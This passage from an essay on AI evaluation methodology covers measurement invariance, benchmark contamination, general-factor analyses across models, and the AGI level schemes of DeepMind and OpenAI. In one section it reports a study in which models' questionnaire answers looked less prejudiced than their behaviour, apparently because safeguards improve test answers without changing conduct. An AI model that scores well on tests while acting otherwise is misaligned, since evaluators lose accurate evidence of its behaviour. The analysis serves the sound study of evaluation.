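1. Is the construct defined? The *Standards* require developers to describe what they intend to measure. Borsboom and his colleagues would also ask whether it is something that could cause a score to rise.
2. Do the tasks cover it? This is a check for underrepresentation, and it also tests Kane's step from the questions on the test to others like them.
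3. Do scores track outside outcomes? Without such evidence, extrapolation from the test to real work is a guess.
4. Are rival explanations excluded? Familiar questions, a likeable style or repeated attempts might explain a high score. When the test was made for people, there is also the question of measurement invariance, or whether a machine's score means the same as a person's.
5. Is the cut score justified, with its error stated? The justification should cover the choice of judges and which mistake they tried harder to avoid.
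6. Are the decider's interests and the decision's consequences examined? A profession can raise its members' incomes by failing more applicants. As Cizek and colleagues report, the 1999 *Standards* ruled out adjusting a licensing exam's pass mark to control how many people pass.

A written definition in a contract or safety policy can answer the first question. The definition may be bad, but everyone can read it. Testers can then look for evidence on coverage, outcomes outside the test and rival explanations. People with opposing interests could in principle accept the same findings.

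Evidence can answer only part of the last two questions. Testers can estimate the standard error, and researchers can study the effects of a decision, but they can't discover how much doubt the parties ought to accept or how to weigh one party's losses against another's. A contract or policy can settle those matters only by procedure. It has to state who sets the cut score, who pays them, what interests they must disclose, what record they keep and who can overrule them. Cizek's definition of standard setting borrows from the legal idea of due process and requires the "proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures". The *Standards* add that a report on expert judges should give their qualifications, explain whether they decided independently and show how far they agreed.

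A company that decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold may gain or lose a lot of money on the result, while a medical board usually doesn't when one candidate passes. The company therefore has more need of a good procedure for setting the pass mark. But even an honest, independent panel that followed every rule could set a careful pass mark on a test that measures the wrong thing, such as a vocabulary test used to measure intelligence.

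## Do ability tests mean the same thing when an AI system takes them?

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on the SAT, the GRE and other American exams with those of human candidates. Colleges have long experience interpreting such scores for teenagers, but the same scores may mean something else for a language model. The comparison is fair only if the exams have measurement invariance, meaning that equal scores indicate equal ability in people and models.

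Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare testing a model this way to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 wouldn't mean the robot was dead. They want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop new ones. Their argument gives good reason not to assume invariance, but it doesn't show that invariance always fails, and researchers can check whether it holds.

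### Equal scores, unequal ability

Sühr and colleagues use a definition from 1993. If F is the distribution of scores X, a test is invariant when

F(X | ability = y, group) = F(X | ability = y).

In words, once we know someone's ability, knowing which group they belong to should not change the scores we expect. To check this, researchers usually fit a line to each part of the test:

score = α + λ × ability + error.

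Here α is the starting level and λ is how steeply scores rise with ability. If α or λ differs between people and models, the same score represents different levels of ability. A weaker form of invariance requires only that λ be the same.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 of an exam's 100 questions and can work out 60 per cent of the rest. It scores 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76. A person who is equally good at unfamiliar questions but has seen none of these before scores 60. For the person, α is 0 and λ is 1, while for the model, α is 40 and λ is 0.6. If all models had memorised the same 40 answers, the exam would still rank them correctly against one another, but it would overstate their ability relative to people's.

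*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) defines data contamination as training a model on examples from the test. It describes how OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and later advertised its o3 model's results on it. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train the model on the problems, and OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept their partnership quiet until the release. Readers of the score had no way to check whether OpenAI had kept to the agreement, though none of this shows that it didn't. Developers can also get much of the benefit of memorisation by choosing training examples that closely resemble the test questions, without copying any.

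Even with new questions, people and models may find different things hard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports how ten models from 2025 did on three tests that psychologists developed for people. In one of them, a player opens boxes to find a token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models had the record from the start, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text with no new information about the boxes. Its low score on the picture version therefore more likely reflects trouble working from the picture than the forgetfulness a low score would suggest in a person.

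Another of the tests, Raven's matrices, requires finding the missing piece of a pattern. People in an earlier study averaged 81 per cent on the picture version, while nine people averaged about 43 per cent on a version made of letters and symbols. The models did better with symbols than with pictures. The size of the human gap means little, because the two versions contain different puzzles and only nine people took the symbol version. The reversal is harder to dismiss, because if both versions measured one ability in the same way for everyone, the version that was harder for people should also have been harder for models.

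The answer format mattered too. When test-takers had to write out the missing symbols instead of choosing from eight options, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56 to 38.5 per cent and GPT-5 rose from 54 to 60.5, while people's scores hardly changed. Claude therefore ranked slightly ahead of GPT-5 on multiple choice but far behind it on written answers.

The same problem is more obvious in personality questionnaires. A person who agrees that she is talkative will usually disagree that she is quiet. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by as much as 1.5 points on the answer scale. Their answers could look consistent on the usual measure of reliability without grouping into the five traits that psychologists find in people. Sühr and colleagues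 add that a model can seem to have an average human personality by giving the same answer to every question. Psychologists score some statements in reverse, so identical answers cancel out and leave a total near the middle of the scale, where many people also score.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values. They tested reliability by rewording the statements, reversing the order of the answer options, and replacing the final colon with a question mark. They also gave the original and reworded statements to 144 Americans.

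Rewording the questions changed most models' answers about as much as it changed people's. Reversing the order of the options changed the models' answers much more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers about sexism, and Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers about racism, as we would expect from a model that chooses an option by its place in the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86 per cent of its answers about sexism, but no more than that when only the punctuation changed, so the order of the options probably didn't cause its inconsistency. Jung and colleagues judged the overall reliability moderate.

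The first check gave weak support for validity. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, as people do, with a correlation of 0.47. Two other correlations, of 0.43 and −0.37, also had the expected sign. But with only 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant in an ordinary two-sided test, and several of these models were closely related.

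Next, Jung and colleagues compared the scores with what models did when a user asked for help:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who said they were white or Black, and the researchers compared how well off those neighbourhoods were.
- For morality, the models advised on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who was underperforming.

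The questionnaire scores had a weak positive or a negative correlation with behaviour. The correlation was negative for sexism and racism, so the models that scored as least prejudiced tended to behave worse. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. Like coaching for a test, those safeguards would improve the answers without changing the behaviour.

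The behavioural measures also have problems. The list of supposedly feminine words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter about a woman will score as more stereotyped partly because of English grammar. In the housing task, Gemma 3 1B treated white and Black users almost identically while the far larger Qwen 2.5 72B showed the widest gap, perhaps because such a small model has too little information about the neighbourhoods to distinguish between them. The tasks may therefore explain some of the mismatch. Even so, this study found no evidence that these questionnaires predict what a model will do, and anyone who wants to use them for that purpose needs such evidence.

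Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, were more positive. They asked four older models 13 questions about whether Amazon's product recommendations were useful and easy to understand, and whether they would buy from Amazon again. The answers mostly grouped together and predicted one another as the theory of technology acceptance predicts. But a model tends to answer the same way every time, which leaves no variation to correlate, so Li and colleagues started each run with a random answer and showed the model all its previous answers before the next question. A model shown that it has just rated the recommendations enjoyable will probably rate them interesting as well. The results therefore show little more than that models can fill in the form as a consistent customer would.

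Ability tests are less vulnerable than imitation tests to a model's manner, because politeness doesn't help it solve an equation. Their designers still have to show what the scores measure.

### What benchmark designers check

Most tests of AI ability are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well designers had justified their benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims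 its designers made.

| What the paper included | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| Some evidence or argument for construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

More than a fifth of the papers gave no definition. Of the definitions given, 47.8 per cent were contested, so only about 41 per cent of all papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. The 53.4 per cent figure for validity is generous, because it includes papers whose designers merely suggested that their tasks were closer to what users want. The low figure for statistics is the hardest to excuse, since a standard error takes only a few minutes to calculate.

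The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, some of which are very important in public claims about AI. Those benchmarks are probably not much better documented.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

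1. Define what the benchmark measures, and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for other skills that affect the score, such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check for contamination and keep some questions secret.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the mistakes models make.
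8. Justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

The third and fourth are especially relevant to exams written for people. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model that does well on it may still make mistakes with larger numbers. A poor choice of tasks can also distort the total score. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular benchmark of general knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average therefore counts law almost six times as heavily, though nobody has argued that knowledge of law is that much better as evidence of intelligence.

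Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its designers considered useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a score is weaker evidence of reasoning in general. Models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind written by other researchers, which suggests that contamination had raised the original scores.

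### Does AI have a general factor?

If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, an average across benchmarks might measure something real, as Spearman believed *g* did. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study of 29 models in which pairs of tasks had an average correlation of 0.56.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Across 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning, every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with a typical 40 to 50 per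 cent for people.

One reason for the difference is that the tests were very long. Models don't get tired, so researchers can ask them thousands of questions, and longer tests contain less random error, which weakens correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people. The tests were also more alike than those in a good test battery for people, with nothing on spatial ability or memory span. Bigger models also did better in general, with a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

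Ilić and Gignac had expected the 12 tests to fall into four groups that psychologists use for human abilities: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. That model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor, which combined knowledge with reading and writing, did fit. This is only a weak reason to avoid interpreting AI systems' scores as if they had a human structure, because the reasoning tests were poor and knowledge and reading are almost inseparable in schoolchildren too.

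Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid the word intelligence. Intelligence tests are supposed to use unfamiliar problems, but a model's training data, which covers much of the internet, may include problems similar to most of those on the tests. They thought the evidence might fit achievement better than intelligence, but left the question open.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor was changing. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, and only 19 models had scores on all five of his main tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of scores that captures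 the most variation between models, then a second total that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first of these totals, or components, captured 90 per cent of the variation.

Each component has an eigenvalue, a number that shows how much variation it captures. Krakauer's were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. From these we can calculate the effective number of dimensions, which would be 5 if all five components mattered equally and 1 if only the first mattered:

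(sum of eigenvalues)² / sum of squared eigenvalues = 5.03² / 20.39 ≈ 1.24.

Krakauer reports 1.23, which follows from his percentages. Either way, the five tests together give little more information about how these 19 models differ than a single test would.

The fall in his title comes from splitting the models by period and using four of the tests:

| Period | Models | Variation captured by the first component |
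|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall to models that write out long chains of reasoning, which improved more at competition mathematics than at other things. He accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. But even if four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would capture about 60 per cent of the variance on average, because so few models leave little room for other components. The figure of 64 per cent is close to what noise would produce.

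His better evidence is that the figure for all five tests fell from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Noise alone would rarely produce a figure as high as 77 per cent, so a general factor was still there. The fall could have happened without models becoming more specialised, because by 2024 many were scoring near the top of the easier tests. Correlations shrink when test-takers barely differ, as happened with Wissler's students at Columbia.

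Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the negative correlations result mostly from the way the factor is removed. When five tests contribute almost equally to a total, subtracting that total leaves five remainders that must roughly cancel out, so their correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pattern among the correlations may still be informative, since competition mathematics stayed linked to science, and school mathematics to programming.

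### Why models are not a sample of people

Suppose we tested children aged five to fifteen on spelling and on throwing a ball. The scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both, so the correlation would not be evidence of a common ability behind them. The same problem arises with AI models, because newer ones tend to do better on every test. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation on each test. When he removed this trend, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The trend therefore explains part of the general factor, but by no means all of it.

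Age is easy to allow for, but models are also related to one another in ways that people in a normal sample are not. Developers build new models from old ones and train them on largely the same text. A page of algebra in everyone's training data may improve several scores at once, much as Thomson's shared dice raised his imaginary boys' scores on several tests without any general ability. Developers also know which benchmarks will appear in the announcement, and they work to improve their scores on all of them. Companies that spend more on this will tend to score higher on every benchmark, so the correlation between benchmarks will partly reflect differences in budget.

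It isn't clear what should count as one test-taker when AI systems take the tests, a question psychologists rarely face with people. Ilić and Gignac had to decide how different two models must be for both to belong in the sample, and they discarded 85 per cent of the models. Their results were similar under less strict rules. Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual, but other researchers create a "population" by giving a single model many personas, and their findings may depend on the personas they choose.

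A general factor still has some uses. It supports ranking the models in the sample by total score, and it lets us guess how a model will do on a similar benchmark it hasn't taken. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, so the finding doesn't depend on one dataset. But a general factor doesn't show that a total score means the same thing for a model as for a person. To test that, researchers would have to give people and models the same unseen questions and compare how each question functions in the two groups.

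A general factor also doesn't measure how able any model is. People of every level of ability show one, and so would a collection of very weak models, as long as the slightly better ones were slightly better at everything. Krakauer thinks the claim that models are approaching AGI should mean that one component is coming to dominate these correlations. That fits what psychologists mean by "general", but it isn't what Gubrud or most people since have meant by AGI. If every model were perfect, the scores would not vary and there would be no general factor.

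## Can AGI be divided into levels?

A general factor can't show how close a model is to AGI. That requires fixed reference points outside the models. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) based theirs on human performance in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind. One was Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel.

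"Levels of AGI" starts from nine existing definitions of AGI or something like it. It rejects one of them, the Turing test, because language models had already passed some versions of it and because the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

### DeepMind's grid

Morris and colleagues rate a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. They classify a system as either narrow, meaning it does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

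| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Online crowd work done by people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
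| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a model's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they classed the chatbots as "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" was closest to what most people had meant by AGI, but that OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, was closer to "Virtuoso AGI".

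The grid is most useful when people disagree over whether AGI has arrived, because they may agree about what the models can do but have different rows in mind. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 348*, suggested pointing policymakers who need a definition of AGI to the levels, since human performance is measurable.

Six principles lie behind the grid:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. An AGI need not be conscious or think as people do.
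2. Measure both breadth and quality.
3. Require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
4. Count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if they are hard to score.
6. Describe the path to AGI and not just the endpoint, as engineers do with the levels of driving automation.

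The fourth and fifth can conflict. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users couldn't write good enough prompts. GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test doubled with the right prompt. A tester therefore has to decide whether to rate a model on its best prompt or an ordinary user's.

### A separate scale for autonomy

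Morris and colleagues rate how much a system does on its own separately from how capable it is. At Level 0, people work without AI. At Level 1, AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker. At Level 2, it is a consultant that might summarise documents on request, and at Level 3, a collaborator that shares the work equally. At Level 4, it is an expert that leads while a person guides it, and at Level 5, an agent that acts alone.

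More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy workable. Morris and colleagues expected Emerging AGI to do well as a consultant, Competent AGI as a collaborator and Expert AGI as an expert, but they thought a full agent would probably need Virtuoso AGI or better. People could still choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. That choice affects the risks, which range from people trusting a consultant too much to an agent pursuing the wrong goals.

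### Where are the models now?

The placements in the grid are now out of date. Morris and colleagues listed only two changes for a September 2025 revision, a new title and the renaming of Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) still puts ChatGPT 4.5 at Emerging in its summary of the levels.

Legg has since used a simpler scale, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds can do, including composing symphonies and devising new scientific theories, and superintelligence goes beyond that. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

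In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, announced the "AGI era". Legg disagreed, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) (roughly, "DeepMind co-founder warns that AI capability must not outrun safety"). He kept to his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI. The 2023 paper matched an older definition of Legg's, very similar to his minimal AGI, to Competent AGI, so he would presumably rate Astra below that level. Yet Wesney's *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) had already placed the leading models of early 2026 firmly in the Competent band, and neither Wesney nor Legg could point to a test that would settle the question.

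Percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. A June 2026 DeepMind report that Legg helped write uses three tiers: AGI, superintelligence and "Universal AI". According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (roughly, "Google announces a 30,000-character roadmap", 2026), the report's threshold for superintelligence is what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years.

### OpenAI's five stages

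OpenAI showed its employees a different scale on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions in the document that Bloomberg reproduced:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language.
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

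The news site Quartz adds that a reasoner can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and that an agent can act for its user for several days. According to PYMNTS, another news site, OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. PYMNTS also describes the fourth stage as AI that can develop innovations. This is more demanding than aiding in invention, which a program could do just by finding useful papers for a chemist.

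DeepMind's levels rank how well a system performs, while OpenAI's stages describe the kind of work it does. A system that reaches the 90th percentile on a task has also reached the 50th, so DeepMind's levels are ordered by definition. OpenAI's stages are not, because a system that can take actions for several days may still reason poorly. A system can also count as an agent while doing the job badly, so OpenAI would have to state how well a system must perform at each stage to turn the stages into a measure.

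*OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) points out that AGI doesn't appear on OpenAI's list. The last stage is a system that can do the work of a whole organisation, which is more than any one person can do, so AGI presumably comes earlier. It might come as early as the third stage if agents could do most paid work.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the stages. In a post later that July, quoted by the 311 Institute, the company called its levels a work in progress. Its more recent announcements use other terms. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports the start of an "AGI era", which matches none of the five stages. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for safeguards before each step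 up in superintelligence.

### What are "most tasks"?

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark. They thought designing one was too complex, and wanted people from other organisations and disciplines to take part. They left open which tasks to include, how many a system must pass and whether some should be compulsory.

"Most tasks" has no definite meaning without a list of tasks. Suppose a model reaches the Competent level on 90 per cent of text-only tasks and 20 per cent of all others. On a list with 50 of each, it passes 55 tasks out of 100, so it counts as Competent AGI. On a list with 30 text-only tasks and 70 others, it passes only 41, so it does not.

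The paper is also inconsistent about the pass mark. It allows testers to assume that a system has reached a given level if it passes the majority of tasks in a future benchmark. It then suggests that the required share will be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100. It also says testers can show that a system is *not* an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that passed 60 per cent of the tasks could meet the first standard and fail the other two.

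Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. New tasks would make it harder for developers to train for the test. But systems rated in different years would have been given different tests, so someone would have to show that their ratings were comparable.

Others have tried to supply the missing numbers. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines its own levels and requires a "self-improving" system to keep getting better in at least one domain for seven consecutive days. Other people can check this rule, but the choice of seven days still needs a justification.

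### Which people?

Suppose 5 per cent of adults can translate between Polish and English, and a model translates better than half of them. It is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it Competent. But it beats the 95 per cent who can't translate at all, so it is at the 97.5th percentile of all adults, close to Virtuoso.

Morris and colleagues chose skilled adults as their comparison group, but did not always use it. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. Against professional illustrators, it might have ranked much lower. DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework, which Burnell and colleagues present as building on the levels, uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This sample makes more sense for basic abilities such as memory than for translation, but it means that percentiles in the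 two DeepMind schemes aren't equivalent.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that such hidden choices largely determine the verdict. They include which humans and tasks are used for the comparison, and the conditions of access and effort. A programmer with a search engine and a week is much harder to match than the same programmer in an exam hall.

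### Can one rank describe an uneven system?

AI systems can be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find no harder, and giving a system a single level hides this unevenness, often called jaggedness. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that jaggedness also makes systems likely to meet different definitions of AGI at widely different times.

Morris and other DeepMind researchers propose a way to report this unevenness in Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They keep the levels but treat a level as the floor of a system's general capability, and they want developers to publish a profile of its peaks and valleys as well. For each task, they calculate

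z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation,

so a model at 0 matches the average person. The spread of a model's z-scores across tasks is its jaggedness index. A model that is equally good, or equally bad, at everything has an index of 0. Two of Google's models serve as an example:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
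| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a normal curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at about the 98th percentile in mathematics and the 15th in visual reasoning. Its average across the two would be at about the 69th percentile, which describes neither ability. Gemini 3 Pro's weaker result was at about the 68th percentile, so the minimum level on these two tasks alone had risen to Competent. The example only illustrates the method, since Morris, Altman and colleagues compare the models with experts for mathematics but with people in general for visual reasoning.

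The profile is a good answer to the complaint that one rank hides too much, but the floor is less convincing. In 2023, a system had to reach a level on most tasks, but the newer paper refers to a floor "across all skills". A system Competent on 95 tasks out of 100 would pass under the old rule and fail under a strict reading of the new one. Morris, Altman and colleagues also expect that systems with high enough peaks could transform society long before their floor reaches AGI. A government that waited for the floor to rise could therefore act too late.

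As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid for treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five levels of generality instead. A system that was excellent at law, medicine and accounting but useless elsewhere would then have its own place on the scale. However, their fourth level requires success in most human task domains, so it also needs an agreed list of those domains.

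### Does progress follow the ladder?

OpenAI's levels place agents before innovators, while DeepMind's autonomy scale places AI that leads scientific discovery at Level 4 and the full agent at Level 5. These orders are nearly opposite, partly because the companies define agents differently. DeepMind's agent needs no continuous oversight, while OpenAI's only has to act for several days. But a narrow system can also skip earlier stages, as AlphaFold did by helping biologists when OpenAI still placed its own models at the chatbot stage, and a general system may be partly at several stages at once.

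*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) bases its levels on the mistakes that models make. The first level is using tools, followed by planning, adapting, keeping track of the situation and common-sense reasoning. Human development is a poor guide to this order, since most people have common sense long before they can plan a project. The paper describes progress through the levels as "not strictly linear" because the abilities overlap and improve in parallel. It recommends using the hierarchy to diagnose what a model still gets wrong, a more modest use than measuring the model's distance from AGI.

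The objection is weaker against percentile levels, because Morris and colleagues allowed for uneven progress. They also warned that the order in which a system gains skills could matter for safety, for instance if it learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Their assumption that particular risks and kinds of autonomy will arrive with particular levels is less certain.

### The six validity questions

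| Question | DeepMind's levels | OpenAI's stages |
|---|---|---|
| Is the construct defined? | Largely, though "most tasks" is vague | Only in a phrase for each stage, and AGI has none |
| Do the tasks cover it? | There is no task list to check | There is no task list to check |
| Do scores track outside outcomes? | The links to risk and autonomy are predictions | Unknown, though several stages describe work that an employer could check |
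| Are rival explanations excluded? | Not yet: familiar questions or expert prompting could raise a percentile | Not yet: a good demonstration could hide frequent failures |
| Is the cut score justified, with its error stated? | No: the percentiles are exact but come without a justification or a margin of error | No: "several days" is the nearest thing to a cut score |
| Are interests and consequences examined? | Consequences are, at length, but the developer rates its own models | The company rated itself and planned to show investors the scale |

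Measurement error is a particular problem at the top of DeepMind's scale. Suppose a model is better than exactly 97 per cent of skilled programmers, which makes it an Expert. If testers compare it with 50 of them chosen at random, the chance that it beats all 50 is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

A system at the Expert level would look Superhuman more than a fifth of the time. No sample can prove that a system outperforms every human, so the Superhuman level needs either a weaker definition or a different kind of evidence.

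The question about interests is already a practical one, because Brockman's company sells Astra and Legg works for a competitor. Legg's doubts may well be justified, but Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by a company that profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be technically sound and still need an independent party to apply it. Neither DeepMind's 2023 paper nor the reported version of OpenAI's stages provides for one.

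## Can a battery of human mental abilities define AGI?

Neither DeepMind's levels nor OpenAI's stages came with a list of tasks. Psychologists have something close to one, because they have spent more than a century sorting human mental abilities and writing tests for them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned the psychologists' work into an exam for machines, on which GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. DeepMind published its own list of abilities in 2026 but proposed no total score. How close AGI looks depends a good deal on whether scores for separate abilities should be combined into one.

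### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The exam is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Most major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow it. Researchers built the theory with factor analysis, which explains many correlations by a few hidden dimensions. Suppose 500 people take 30 tests. Their scores on vocabulary, reading and general knowledge correlate strongly with one another but weakly with their scores on mazes and shape puzzles, which also correlate strongly with one another. An analyst would infer one factor behind the verbal tests and another behind the spatial ones. If people who are high on one factor tend to be high on the other, the analyst can analyse the factors in the same way and find a broader factor behind both.

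Carroll did this with hundreds of published datasets and reported the results in 1993. *Giftedness* describes his three layers, with more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones such as visual perception in the middle, and the general factor, *g*, at the top. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that the data came from 19 countries, only one of them African (South Africa).

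Horn and Carroll agreed less than the theory's name suggests. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that a test author, Richard Woodcock, got them to accept a joint label in 1999, mainly so that people working on two intelligence tests could discuss their shared model. Horn thought *g* was only a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological but admitted it could be "merely a mathematical artifact". Both men came to dislike the label, and McGrew now recommends the plural "CHC theories".

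A more serious criticism is that the evidence was circular. Test designers used the theory to create the Woodcock–Johnson intelligence tests, then used data from those tests to confirm the theory. McGrew, who worked on the tests and later co-wrote "A Definition of AGI", accepts the gist of this criticism for the early years but considers it moot today. He cites a study of six test batteries and more than 3,900 people that supported the theory's classification of all but one of 66 tests. This answer is good but incomplete, because by then the theory had shaped most of the major tests. Other psychologists object that CHC describes how abilities cluster without explaining why.

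The middle layer is the weakest part for anyone who wants to define AGI. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* notes that *g* appears in almost every dataset but that researchers found it hard to agree on the abilities below it. Carroll listed eight broad abilities, a later version of CHC has 16, and the AGI exam uses ten.

### The well-educated adult

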